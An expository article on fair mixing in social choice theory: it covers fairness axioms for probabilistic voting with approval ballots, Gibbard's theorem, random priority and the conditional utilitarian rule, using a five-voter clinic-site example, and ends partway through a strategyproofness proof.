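# Fair Mixing: Giving Groups Proportional Chances of a Single Shared Outcome

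## One outcome shared as probabilities

Fair mixing is a problem in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into common decisions. A group must choose exactly one of several outcomes, its members disagree about which, and the outcome can't be divided among them. Voting usually selects the outcome with the most support. If sixty of a hundred members like x and the other forty like y, x wins. If the same group faces the same kind of question next month, x wins again, and the forty get nothing for as long as they remain the minority.

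The alternative is to give each outcome a probability and then draw one at random. Here x would be chosen with probability 60 percent and y with probability 40 percent. Ordinary voting already uses chance to break ties. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) points out that when two people disagree about two options, no rule without chance can pick a winner and still treat both the people and the options alike. Fair mixing extends the use of chance from ties to disagreement in general.

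The first formal studies of voting rules that produce lotteries date from around 1970. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gave the problem its current form: a community must select exactly one of a finite set of alternatives, the ballots determine a probability for each, and a chance device picks one according to those probabilities. Gibbard had voters rank all the alternatives and found that very few schemes leave nobody a reason to lie. In 2005 Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong had voters sort the alternatives into liked and disliked instead, and also asked that every voter get a fair share of the result. The name "fair mixing" comes from Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, who start from the principle that choosing a single outcome with certainty is "prima facie unfair". Much the same mathematics is also called budget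 division, portioning or randomized social choice, and the outcomes are also called candidates, projects or alternatives.

### Ballots, mixtures and utility

There are n voters and a finite set of outcomes. Voter i hands in an approval ballot Aᵢ, which is the set of outcomes that voter likes, with no ranking among them. A mixture p is a list of probabilities, one number p(x) for each outcome x, none of them negative and all together summing to 1. A rule f turns any collection of ballots A into a mixture f(A). A voter's utility is the total probability that the mixture gives to the outcomes on that voter's (honest) ballot:

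uᵢ(p) = the sum of p(x) over all x in Aᵢ.

Utility runs from 0 to 1, and in a lottery it is the chance that the voter will like the outcome. Attitudes to risk don't affect which lottery a voter prefers, because with only two grades of outcome, cautious and reckless voters both want the larger chance of something they like. The drawback is that the ballot is crude, since it counts an outcome someone can barely accept the same as one they love. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, defend approval ballots as a good trade-off between how much voters can express and how hard they have to think. Moulin (2024), in *Fair Mixing and participatory democracy*, also notes that they simplify the mathematics.

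A small example is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong. A committee of five voters must choose one of four sites, a, b, c and d, for a single clinic.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | | | | ✓ |
| Voter 2 | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Voter 3 | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Voter 4 | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Voter 5 | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Approvals | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The utilitarian rule puts all the probability on the outcome with the most approvals, or splits it equally among the tied outcomes. It is called utilitarian because it maximizes the sum of the voters' utilities, since probability on an outcome adds to that sum once for every voter who approves of it. In the example, the rule picks d. Voters 1, 2 and 5 get utility 1, and voters 3 and 4 get 0, although both approve of a.

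### Lottery, time share or budget share

The formulas also apply when p(x) is a share of time or money. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues mostly have such cases in mind: a club scheduling weekly meetings when no single day suits everybody, a public broadcaster dividing its hours among languages, and a city dividing funds between a library, a sports center and a concert hall. In *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) add a seminar whose day rotates according to a poll, with 10 percent of the sessions on Wednesday, 50 on Thursday and 40 on Friday. If p(x) is a share of time, a voter with utility 0.4 can attend four sessions in ten. If it is a share of a budget, 40 percent of the money goes to projects that voter likes. The simple utility formula fits these cases somewhat less well, since it can't represent a viewer who values a blend of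 news and films above either alone.

When an outcome is indivisible, the mixture can only be read as a lottery. The committee will build only one clinic, so it can divide only the probability among the sites. After the draw, a voter whose utility was 0.4 under the mixture has either a site they like or one they dislike.

That difference matters to the case for mixing, even though every theorem holds under every reading. Brandt observes that a lottery can select an outcome that a majority opposes and may resist, whereas dividing time or money carries no such danger. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024) note in *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* that when there is one final winner, it seems desirable to rely on voters' preferences and leave as little as possible to chance, but fairness favors spreading the probability out. For rare votes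 with high stakes, *Fair mixing* treats a single certain outcome as the ideal and a lottery as second best.

Recurring decisions fall between these readings. If a group makes an independent draw every week, the frequency of each outcome tends toward its probability. A voter with utility 0.4 has about a 95% chance of liking the outcome in 30 to 50 of the first 100 draws. A lottery is nearly a time share only if it is repeated often enough.

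### Efficiency, and how good outcomes make a wasteful mixture

A mixture is efficient if no other mixture makes some voter better off without making any voter worse off. In symbols, p is efficient when there is no mixture q with uᵢ(q) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every voter i and uᵢ(q) > uᵢ(p) for at least one.

A single outcome is dominated if another outcome has all the same supporters and at least one more. In the example, the supporters of a are voters 3 and 4, those of b are 3 and 5, those of c are 2 and 4, and those of d are 1, 2 and 5. None of these sets contains another, so no outcome is dominated, and choosing any one of the four is efficient. A mixture of them can still be inefficient, and a coin toss between b and c is one example.

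| Mixture | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ b, ½ c | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| ½ a, ½ d | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Counting approvals explains this. Voters 2 to 5 each approve exactly one of b and c, and voter 1 approves neither. Every voter approves exactly one of a and d. So if a mixture puts at least some positive probability ε on each of b and c, we can shift ε from b to a and ε from c to d. This raises voter 1's chance of an approved outcome by ε and leaves the other voters' chances unchanged.

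Some natural rules are inefficient. If the committee sets each site's probability in proportion to its approvals, a, b and c each get 2/9 and d gets 3/9. Voter 1 then has utility 3/9. Moving the probability of b and c to a and d, split equally, would raise that to 5/9 without changing the other four voters' utilities.

Moulin notes that a mixture in this example is wasteful exactly when b and c both have positive probability. The shift just described shows that such mixtures are wasteful. Brandl and colleagues state a general test that shows the others are efficient. A mixture is efficient if and only if it maximizes the weighted sum of utilities for some positive weights on the voters. This means that every outcome with positive probability must tie for the highest weighted number of approvals. If voter 3 has weight 2 and everyone else has weight 1, then a, b and d score 3 each and c scores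 2, so every mixture of a, b and d is efficient. If voter 4 has the double weight instead, then a, c and d score 3 each and b scores 2, so every mixture of a, c and d is efficient. No weights can put b and c at the top together, because a and d together receive all the weight that b and c do, plus voter 1's, so a or d must score higher. The test also shows that efficiency depends only on which outcomes have positive probability, not on how large those probabilities are.

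This trap cannot occur with at most three outcomes or at most four voters, because every mixture of undominated outcomes is then efficient. The committee of five with four sites is therefore the smallest possible case. *Fair mixing* credits this result to Conal Duddy. In the same paper, Aziz and colleagues prove that the trap also disappears when the outcomes can be placed on a line so that each voter likes an unbroken stretch of it, as might happen with meeting times or with positions from left to right. The four sites cannot be placed on such a line because the two-site ballots link them in a ring, from a to b, b to d, d to c and c back to a.

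The coin toss between b and c is efficient ex post, meaning judged by the outcome after the draw, because neither site is dominated. But it is inefficient ex ante, meaning judged by the chances it offers before the draw, because it needlessly gives up half a chance for voter 1. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy, 2022) uses the same example with different labels to show that when two camps toss a coin between their favorites, the compromise can be inefficient even if each favorite is efficient on its own. Both camps could replace the coin toss without making anyone worse off. From here on, efficiency means ex ante efficiency, which is the stricter standard.

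### Honest ballots and a reason to vote

A rule can only work with the ballots it gets, and voters may have reasons to shade them. Voter 5, who likes b and d, might leave d off the ballot, trust voters 1 and 2 to carry it, and hope to pull some extra probability toward b. A rule is strategyproof if no such trick ever pays. Write A₋ᵢ for the ballots of everyone except voter i, and A′ᵢ for any false ballot that i might submit. Strategyproofness then requires

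uᵢ(f(A)) ≥ uᵢ(f(A₋ᵢ, A′ᵢ))

for every voter, every collection of ballots and every possible lie, with utility always reckoned by what the voter truly likes. The condition is demanding, because it has to hold even for a voter who knows exactly how all the others will vote. The argument for it is that without it one cannot expect true ballots, and a rule that is efficient for false ballots may be quite inefficient for the people who cast them.

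Strict participation concerns the voter who wonders whether to turn up at all. It requires that voting always bring a gain, unless the voter would be fully satisfied without it. If f(A₋ᵢ) is the mixture that results when voter i stays home, then

uᵢ(f(A)) > uᵢ(f(A₋ᵢ)) whenever uᵢ(f(A₋ᵢ)) < 1,

and where the absent voter would already have utility 1, voting must not reduce it. Aziz and colleagues want the strict inequality for a practical reason. People who feel that their ballot changes nothing stay home or hand in a blank one, and the count then misrepresents what the group thinks.

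The utilitarian rule is efficient because it maximizes the sum of utilities, and any change that helped one voter and hurt none would raise that sum further. It is also strategyproof. A voter can lie only by adding disliked outcomes to the ballot or removing liked ones. Adding a disliked outcome can only help it win or tie, and removing a liked one can only stop it from winning outright or tying. A voter who already likes every top outcome has nothing to gain. A rule can meet both standards and still give two voters in five nothing, so fairness has to be defined by separate standards.

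The rule fails strict participation, as the committee example shows. Without voter 3's ballot, a and b have one approval each, c has two and d has three. Without voter 4's ballot as well, a drops to none and c to one. Site d wins with or without these ballots, so voters 3 and 4 gain nothing even if both vote.

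## Fair shares for individuals and groups

Under the utilitarian rule, voters 3 and 4 of the clinic committee get nothing. The weakest fairness standard excludes only that. Positive share requires

uᵢ(p) > 0 for every voter i.

A mixture that puts all its probability on d fails the standard, but moving 1/1000 of the probability to a is enough to pass, because voters 3 and 4 both like a. So the standard does little more than rule out mixtures that give some voter no chance of an outcome they like.

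Individual fair share puts a number on the minimum:

uᵢ(p) ≥ 1/n for every voter i.

The idea is that each of the n voters controls an equal share of the decision and would use it on something they like. Aziz and colleagues note that guarantees of this kind go back to the earliest mathematical work on dividing a cake. On the committee, the minimum is 1/5, so the mixture with 1/1000 on outcome a fails. Some mixture always passes, because each voter can name one outcome they like, and each outcome can receive 1/n for every voter who named it.

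### Why numbers should count

Take again the hundred voters of whom sixty like only x and forty like only y. A mixture of 99 percent x and 1 percent y gives everyone at least 1/100, so it meets individual fair share, although the forty together get no more than a single voter could claim. Unanimous fair share closes this gap for people who vote alike. For every group S whose members all hand in the same ballot,

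uᵢ(p) ≥ |S|/n for every i in S,

where |S| is the number of members. Here x must get at least 60 percent and y at least 40, which leaves only the 60–40 mixture. An even split fails as well, because it shortchanges the sixty. Aziz and colleagues still expect the condition to matter mostly to minorities, since a small group is much more likely than a large one to agree completely.

Unanimous fair share applies only to groups whose ballots are identical, though, so one extra tick on a ballot takes a voter out of the group. On the clinic committee no two ballots are the same, so it requires only that each voter's approved sites have a total probability of at least 1/5. The mixture with 1/5 on a and 4/5 on d meets this requirement. Yet voters 3 and 4 make up two fifths of the committee, and the sites that either of them approves have a total probability of only 1/5.

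Group fair share drops the requirement of identical ballots. For every group S whatsoever,

the sum of p(x) over all outcomes x that at least one member of S likes ≥ |S|/n.

Voters 3 and 4 can now insist that a, b and c together get 2/5, and the mixture fails. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong stated this condition in a 2002 working paper. Duddy (2015) arrived at it independently in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences*, calling it "proportional sharing", after arguing that an earlier criterion allowed unfair rules. Duddy's examples of groups are a social class, a gender and an ethnic group. Because the condition covers every subset of the voters, nobody has to decide beforehand which groups deserve protection. However, the guarantee is fairly weak, because it gives each group only a proportional chance that at least one of its members will like the outcome.

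### Splitting a mixture into personal parts

Group fair share can be described more concretely. Suppose each of the n voters receives 1/n of the probability and may distribute it only among outcomes they like. Adding up their shares gives a mixture. Brandl and colleagues call a mixture decomposable if it can arise in this way, and state that a mixture is decomposable exactly when it meets group fair share.

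One direction is immediate. Together, the members of a group S assign |S|/n of the probability, all of it to outcomes that at least one of them likes, so those outcomes get at least |S|/n.

We can prove the converse using a network of pipes. Water runs from a source to each voter through a pipe of capacity 1/n. Pipes of unlimited capacity lead from each voter to the outcomes that voter likes, and a pipe of capacity p(x) leads from each outcome x to a drain. A split into personal parts is a flow of total volume 1, which fills every pipe leaving the source and every pipe entering the drain. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity that must be cut to separate the source from the drain. For any cut, let T be the group of voters whose pipes from the source remain uncut.

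- Cutting off all the other voters costs (n − |T|)/n.
- Water still reaches every outcome that a member of T likes, because no finite cut severs an unlimited pipe. The cut must therefore sever those outcomes' pipes to the drain.
- By group fair share, these pipes have a total capacity of at least |T|/n.

Every cut therefore has capacity at least 1, so a flow of value 1 exists, and the flow from voter i to outcome x is the amount i spends on x. Because of the equivalence, a single flow computation can replace a check of all 2ⁿ groups.

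### When a group agrees on something

Voters can each put their own part of the probability on outcomes they like and still coordinate badly. Aziz and colleagues' paper on payment schemes gives an example with six voters, whose ballots are {a, b₁}, {a, b₂}, {a, b₃}, {b₁}, {b₂} and {b₃}. The mixture with 1/3 on each of b₁, b₂ and b₃ splits into personal parts, since two voters can put their parts on each outcome. It is also efficient, because each of the last three voters likes only one outcome, and keeping all three at utility 1/3 uses up all the probability. But the first three voters, half the electorate, all like a. If they pooled their parts on it, each would get utility 1/2 from a alone, compared with 1/3 in this mixture.

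Tang, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare*, give an extreme example of this problem. All n voters like one common project, and each also likes a private project that nobody else does. Spending 1/n of the budget on each private project meets group fair share but gives every voter a utility of 1/n, whereas spending the whole budget on the common project would give every voter a utility of 1.

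Average fair share addresses such cases. For every group S whose members have at least one liked outcome in common,

(1/|S|) · (the sum of uᵢ(p) over all i in S) ≥ |S|/n.

The right-hand side is what each member would get if the group put all its parts on the common outcome. The condition covers only groups whose members all like some common outcome, because otherwise it could be impossible to satisfy. For example, if every voter likes a different single outcome, the group of all voters would have to average 1.

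On the clinic committee this standard leaves exactly one mixture. Write a, b, c and d for the probabilities of the four sites. Voters 1, 2 and 5 all like d and are three fifths of the committee, so their utilities must sum to at least 3 · 3/5 = 9/5. Voters 3 and 4 both like a, so theirs must sum to at least 2 · 2/5 = 4/5. Written out, the two requirements are

b + c + 3d ≥ 9/5
2a + b + c ≥ 4/5.

Adding them gives 2a + 2b + 2c + 3d ≥ 13/5. The four probabilities sum to 1, so the left side is 2 + d, and d ≥ 3/5. That leaves at most 2/5 for a, b and c together. The second requirement is a + (a + b + c) ≥ 4/5, so a must be at least 2/5. Therefore a = 2/5, d = 3/5, and b and c are both 0.

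This mixture satisfies the definition. Voters 1, 2 and 5 each have utility 3/5 and voters 3 and 4 each have 2/5, so both groups get exactly their fair share. The supporters of b (voters 3 and 5) and of c (voters 2 and 4) average 1/2 and need only 2/5. Every smaller group also has more than it needs. The definition rules out the wasteful coin toss between b and c, although efficiency is not one of its requirements.

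### What a group could do on its own

Core fair share starts from what a group could achieve by walking away with its part. Aziz and colleagues compare it to cumulative voting, in which voters may pile several votes on one candidate so that a minority can secure a seat. A mixture p meets core fair share if there is no group S and no mixture q with

(|S|/n) · uᵢ(q) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every i in S, and strictly greater for at least one.

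The members of S control only |S|/n of the probability and must assume the rest goes to outcomes they dislike. They have an objection if they could still all do at least as well as under the proposed mixture, and at least one of them could do better. In the six-voter example, the three voters who support outcome a have an objection, because putting half the probability on a gives them 1/2 instead of 1/3.

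When S is the whole electorate, the condition is efficiency, so every mixture that meets core fair share is efficient. Tang and colleagues use a slightly weaker version in which every member of the objecting group must strictly gain. Applied to the whole electorate, that version excludes only mixtures that could be improved for everybody at once, so it doesn't guarantee full efficiency.

Either version implies group fair share. Suppose the outcomes liked by at least one member of S have a total probability below |S|/n. The group could use its |S|/n share of the probability to give each of these outcomes its current probability, then spread the remainder over all of them, and every member would gain.

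### Neither average nor core fair share implies the other

Both standards improve on group fair share in the six-voter example. *Fair mixing* uses two small examples to show that neither standard contains the other.

Four voters have ballots {a}, {a, b}, {b} and {c}, and a mixture puts 7/20 on a, 7/20 on b and 3/10 on c. Their utilities are 7/20, 7/10, 7/20 and 3/10. The mixture satisfies average fair share because the two supporters of a average 21/40, above the required 1/2, as do the two supporters of b, and each voter alone gets more than the required 1/4. But the first three voters control 3/4 of the probability. If they put 3/8 on a and 3/8 on b, their utilities rise to 3/8, 3/4 and 3/8. Average fair share does not apply to these three as a group, because no outcome is on all three ballots.

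For the reverse case, Aziz and colleagues use five voters with ballots {a}, {a, b, c}, {c, d}, {b, d} and {d}. These are not the voters from the clinic example. The mixture puts 1/5 on a, 3/20 on b, 3/20 on c and 1/2 on d, giving voters 1 to 5 utilities of 4/20, 10/20, 13/20, 13/20 and 10/20. Because voters 1 and 2 both like a, average fair share entitles them to an average utility of 8/20. Their average is 7/20, so the mixture fails average fair share.

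Showing that it meets core fair share takes more work, since no group of any size may have an objection.

| Group size | Its part | Why no such group objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/20 | Everyone already has at least 4/20. |
| 2 | 8/20 | Every pair has a member who already has 10/20 or more. |
| 3 | 12/20 | Voters 3 and 4 already have 13/20, so only voters 1, 2 and 5 could join. Voter 1 needs 4/20 on a and voter 5 needs 10/20 on d, which is 14/20. |
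| 4 | 16/20 | With voter 1, the group also contains voter 3 or 4. These two like nothing in common and need 4/20 + 13/20 = 17/20. Without voter 1, voters 2 and 5 like nothing in common and need 20/20. |
| 5 | 20/20 | Give voter 2 weight 2 and the others weight 1. Every outcome then scores 3, so every mixture is efficient. |

Voters 1 and 2 could put their joint 2/5 on a, which would double voter 1's utility. But voter 2's utility would drop from 1/2 to 2/5, so voter 2 would refuse. A single unwilling member can block an objection, whereas average fair share depends only on the group's total utility.

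Core fair share and average fair share each guarantee an approximate version of the other, as Aziz and colleagues prove in the payment-schemes paper. Suppose a mixture meets core fair share, and s of the n voters all like x. At least one of these s voters has utility s/n or more, because otherwise they would all gain by putting their parts on x. By the same argument, one of the remaining s − 1 has at least (s − 1)/n, and so on down to 1/n. The group's average utility is therefore at least (s + 1)/(2n), which is more than half of the s/n that average fair share requires. Conversely, if a mixture meets average fair share, no group acting alone could multiply all its members' utilities by more than 1 + ln n, which is about 5.6 for a hundred voters. In the four-voter example, the factor is only 15/14.

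Core fair share implies group fair share, which implies unanimous fair share, which implies individual fair share, which implies positive share. Average fair share also implies unanimous fair share, because voters with the same ballot have the same utility, but it does not imply group fair share. In the four-voter example, the first three voters are 3/4 of the electorate, but the outcomes they approve, a and b, have a total probability of only 7/10. This is a counterexample to Tang and colleagues, who list group fair share as a consequence of average fair share, and to Aziz and colleagues, who treat it as a weakening of average fair share in their paper on approximate strategyproofness. The mistake is easy to miss because the Nash-welfare lottery, the one commonly studied rule that meets average fair share, also meets group fair share.

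### Polarized societies

The four voters are also a simple example of a divided society, since voters 1 to 3 like only a and b, while voter 4 likes only c. Aziz and colleagues call ballots polarized when voters and outcomes can be sorted into camps so that every voter likes only outcomes in their own camp.

Group fair share fixes how much each camp gets. A camp with n_k of the n voters must have at least n_k/n on its outcomes, and since these minimums already sum to 1, no camp can have more. What happens inside a camp is the subject of decentralization. It requires that the utilities of one camp's members depend on how many voters the other camps have, and never on what those voters prefer among their own outcomes. In its full, proportional form it means that for every voter i in camp k,

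uᵢ(f(A)) = (n_k/n) · uᵢ(f(Aᵏ)),

where Aᵏ contains only the ballots of camp k. The camp divides its part just as it would have divided the whole if nobody else existed.

Suppose five people who like only a new site, e, join the five original members of the clinic committee. A decentralized rule that chose site a with probability 2/5 and site d with probability 3/5 now chooses site a with probability 1/5, site d with probability 3/10 and site e with probability 1/2. If the newcomers then disagree about e and another site, f, the probabilities of sites a and d stay the same.

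Under rules without this property, disagreements within one camp can affect another camp's share. Suppose three voters each like a different outcome. The utilitarian rule gives each outcome 1/3, but if voter 3 switches to voter 2's favorite, voter 1's share drops to 0. Under a rule that maximizes the smallest utility, the same switch raises voter 1's share from 1/3 to 1/2. Voter 1's camp has not changed in size or opinion in either case. The requirement applies only under complete polarization, so it does not apply if even one voter likes an outcome from each camp.

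### What the axioms take as given

Every fair-share formula above except the one for positive share divides by n, and none of them specifies who should be counted in n. Voters 3 and 4 have a joint claim to 2/5 because the committee has five members. If it had fifty, with the same two wanting a, their joint claim would be 1/25. Patients who have no vote have no claim, however much the site matters to them.

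Voters without an opinion raise the same question. Moulin treats ignoring people who like every outcome or none as part of the model. People who like nothing have to be excluded, since no mixture could give them a positive share. The case for excluding people who like everything is less clear. Suppose three voters like only x, two like only y, and five like both. If the five don't count, unanimous fair share guarantees the two who like only y a probability of 2/5. If the five do count, n is 10 and the guarantee falls to 1/5, even though the five also like y. Average and core fair share don't restore it, because both allow a mixture with 4/5 on x.

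The list of outcomes is another given. Duplicates do no harm here, because the axioms depend only on the total probability of the outcomes on each ballot. Splitting site d into two variants with the same supporters changes nobody's claim. (It would matter under the rule that sets probabilities in proportion to approvals, where d would rise from 3/9 to 6/12. Tang and colleagues find that this rule meets none of the fairness conditions they study.)

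Leaving a site off the list can make some voters worse off. Suppose site a had been omitted, so that voter 3 could approve only b and voter 4 only c. Voters 1, 2 and 5 still have a claim to an average of 3/5, which now forces d's share to be at least 2/5. That leaves at most 3/5 for b and c together, so voters 3 and 4 average at most 3/10, where they had 2/5 before. A mixture on the shorter list can fully satisfy average fair share despite this loss, because the axioms compare a mixture only with others on the same list.

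## Random dictatorship and the conditional utilitarian rule

A fairness standard narrows down the acceptable mixtures, but a group still needs a rule to choose one based on its ballots. The oldest candidate is random dictatorship. Each voter ranks the outcomes, the group draws one ballot at random, and the top outcome on that ballot wins. Each of the n voters therefore has a 1/n chance of deciding the outcome. If 40 of 100 voters rank y first, y wins with probability 40 percent.

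When each voter likes only one outcome, unanimous fair share requires exactly the probabilities that random dictatorship gives. Voters can also safely report their true favorite. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and it then decides the outcome, so ranking anything other than their favorite first can only hurt the voter.

### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard showed that if there are at least three outcomes and voters rank all of them without ties, every strategyproof rule that never chooses an outcome when everyone prefers the same alternative is a random dictatorship. Strategyproof here means that no false ranking ever raises a voter's expected utility, whatever utilities the voter assigns to the outcomes, as long as they fit the true ranking. For example, someone who ranks x over y over z may find y nearly as good as x or nearly as bad as z, and lying must not help in either case. The voters'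 chances of being the dictator are fixed in advance and may be unequal, but if the rule treats voters alike, each has a chance of 1/n.

Gibbard credits this version to Hugo Sonnenschein and derives it from a broader theorem that every strategyproof rule, efficient or not, is a lottery over simpler rules of two types. Under a "unilateral" rule only one voter's ballot has an effect, and under a "duple" rule only two particular outcomes can win. For example, drawing two outcomes at random and holding a majority vote between them is a lottery over duple rules.

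Gibbard proves the broader theorem by considering a voter who swaps two adjacent outcomes, x and y, in their ranking. Under a strategyproof rule, the swap can move probability only between x and y. If it changed the total probability of the outcomes ranked above them, a voter who cared almost only about getting one of those outcomes would gain either by making the swap or by undoing it. Gibbard then shows that the amount moved is a sum of two terms, one depending only on the swapping voter's own ranking and the other only on how the voters rank x against y. The first kind of term adds up to unilateral rules, and the second to duple rules.

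With three or more outcomes, efficiency then leaves only lotteries over dictators. Suppose the lottery included a duple rule for x and y. If everyone ranked z above both, efficiency would require x and y to have probability zero, yet the duple rule would still choose one of them. So only unilateral rules remain. Take one that voter k controls, and suppose k ranks x above y. If everyone else also ranked x above y, then y could not win. But the others' ballots don't affect this rule, so y cannot win however they vote. The same holds for every outcome below k's favorite, so k is a dictator. The argument fails with only two outcomes because there is no z, and majority voting is then both strategyproof and efficient.

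The efficiency condition excludes some tempting compromises. Suppose the drawn voter's first choice wins with probability 2/3 and their second choice with probability 1/3. This rule is strategyproof, but if all voters rank x first and y second, y wins a third of the time. With three outcomes, a majority vote on a random pair has the same defect. If everyone ranks x over y over z, y wins whenever the draw leaves out x.

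Gibbard regarded the theorem as a negative result. He called any lottery over unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions" and listed random dictatorship among his "unattractive" examples. One problem with random dictatorship is that it ignores second choices, however widely shared. Researchers who study fair mixing value the rule because it gives each group a proportional chance, a property that played no part in Gibbard's argument.

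Later work has mostly found the theorem hard to get around. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) allows some probability on outcomes that everyone ranks below some other outcome, and finds that the less of this probability a strategyproof rule permits, the closer the rule must be to a random dictatorship. The main alternative in the paper is the randomized Copeland rule, which picks two outcomes at random and takes a majority vote between them. Among strategyproof rules, it guarantees the highest probability to an outcome that would beat every other in a two-way vote, but that probability is still low. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, so an outcome that everyone ranks first wins with probability 9/45, and one that everyone ranks second wins with probability 8/45.

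Requiring a rule to make honesty safe only for voters with certain utilities does not help much either. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) considers voters who are nearly indifferent between their first and second choices. When all but k of the n voters rank the same outcome first, random dictatorship gives that outcome a probability of (n − k)/n. An efficient rule that makes honesty safe for the nearly indifferent voters cannot guarantee the outcome a much higher probability.

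The theorem depends on how varied preferences may be. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that strategyproofness singles out random dictatorship only on rich domains of preferences, and that smaller domains allow more strategyproof rules. For example, when voters have approval preferences, the utilitarian rule is strategyproof and efficient and treats all voters alike, but it is very different from a random dictatorship.

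### When the drawn voter likes several outcomes

Random dictatorship picks the favorite of a randomly drawn voter, but an approval ballot may not identify a single favorite. On the clinic committee, voter 1 likes only d, but each of the others likes two sites. If voter 3's ballot is drawn, the choice between a and b is still open.

The simplest answer is to choose at random among the outcomes the drawn voter likes. On the committee, this gives a, b and c a probability of 1/5 each and d a probability of 2/5. This rule is fair and strategyproof, because each voter controls 1/n of the probability, all of it goes to outcomes they like, and they cannot affect the rest. But it is inefficient. Suppose one voter likes x and y and everybody else likes only x. When that voter is drawn, y wins half the time, though x would be just as good for that voter and better for everybody else.

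If the drawn voter has several tied favorites, other voters' preferences can settle the choice without making the drawn voter worse off. Gibbard had noticed that ties make such rules possible, and gave the example of a fixed dictator whose ties a "prime henchman" breaks. That rule is strategyproof, but it is neither unilateral nor duple, nor a lottery over unilateral and duple rules, so the broader theorem fails once voters can express indifference. A fixed dictator is unfair, but two other rules use the same idea while treating voters equally.

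### Random priority

Random priority puts the voters in a random order, with all orders equally likely. The first voter keeps only the outcomes they like. Each later voter in turn keeps only the liked outcomes among those that remain, or is skipped if none of them remain. On the committee, two voters are always enough to settle the choice:

| First in the order | Sites left | What settles the choice | Contribution to the mixture |
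|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | d | Nothing more to settle | d 1/5 |
| Voter 2 | c, d | Whoever comes first among 1, 4 and 5: voter 4 picks c, the others d | c 1/15, d 2/15 |
| Voter 3 | a, b | Whoever comes first of 4 and 5: voter 4 picks a, voter 5 picks b | a 1/10, b 1/10 |
| Voter 4 | a, c | Whoever comes first of 2 and 3: voter 2 picks c, voter 3 picks a | a 1/10, c 1/10 |
| Voter 5 | b, d | Whoever comes first among 1, 2 and 3: voter 3 picks b, the others d | b 1/15, d 2/15 |

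The contributions add up to 1/5 for a, 1/6 for b, 1/6 for c and 7/15 for d.

Voters can never gain by lying, whatever the order. If any remaining outcome is one the voter likes, an honest ballot guarantees a liked outcome, and if none is, no ballot helps. Group fair share holds because the first voter in the order always likes the result. Each voter is first with probability 1/n, so the mixture can be split into shares of 1/n, one per voter, each going only to outcomes that voter likes. Strict participation also holds. If an order of the other voters leads to an outcome a newcomer likes, it still does after the newcomer is inserted anywhere in it. If it doesn't, the newcomer gets a liked outcome at least when placed first.

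Random priority's weak point is efficiency. In the committee example, it puts probability 1/6 on each of the wasteful pair b and c, so voter 1 loses a 1/6 chance of an outcome they like and nobody benefits.

With full rankings that allow ties, such waste can occur with only four voters. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) gives an example in which random priority chooses a and b with probability 5/12 each and c and d with probability 1/12 each, although all four voters would be strictly better off with an even chance of a or b. The paper also proves that, with at least four voters and four outcomes, no rule is both efficient and strategyproof on all rankings with ties if it treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike and agrees with random dictatorship whenever every voter has a single favorite.

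### The conditional utilitarian rule

The conditional utilitarian rule gives each voter's 1/n to the outcome with the most approvals in the whole electorate among those the voter likes, split equally if several tie. Approval counts thus settle the drawn voter's choice. Duddy introduced the rule in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* and noted that it is strategyproof, and Aziz and colleagues named it and worked out its other properties. Brandl and colleagues use donations to explain the same kind of coordination. If one donor approves charities a and b and another approves b and c, both should give to b, so that twice as much money goes to a charity each approves.

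Site d has three approvals from the committee, and the other sites have two each. Voters 1, 2 and 5 therefore put their whole fifth on d. Voter 3 splits their fifth between a and b, and voter 4 splits theirs between a and c. The table below compares the results with the other mixtures and lists utilities in the last five columns.

| | a | b | c | d | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
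| Random choice among the drawn voter's likes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Random priority | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Conditional utilitarian rule | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| An improvement on it | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The conditional utilitarian rule still wastes some utility, since the mixture in the last row raises voter 1's utility from 0.6 to 0.7 without changing anyone else's. No strategyproof rule can avoid all such waste and still give every voter a positive chance. The waste is smaller than under random priority, and the five utilities sum to 2.6 instead of about 2.47, but voters 3 and 4 are worse off.

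The rule treats outcomes with exactly the same supporters as one when it splits a voter's share. Otherwise, listing site a twice would send two thirds of voter 3's fifth to a. The result also depends on whether voters who like everything are counted, because their shares go to the most popular outcome. With three voters for x, two for y and five for both, x gets 8/10 if the five count and 3/5 if they don't. The rule keeps its honesty and fairness properties either way.

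### Why honest ballots are safe

An honest ballot already sends a voter's whole share to outcomes she likes, so lying could help her only by redirecting other voters' shares. A lie can affect the share of another voter, j, only by changing the outcomes' counts. Leaving out an outcome the lying voter likes lowers its count by one, and adding one she dislikes raises its count by one.

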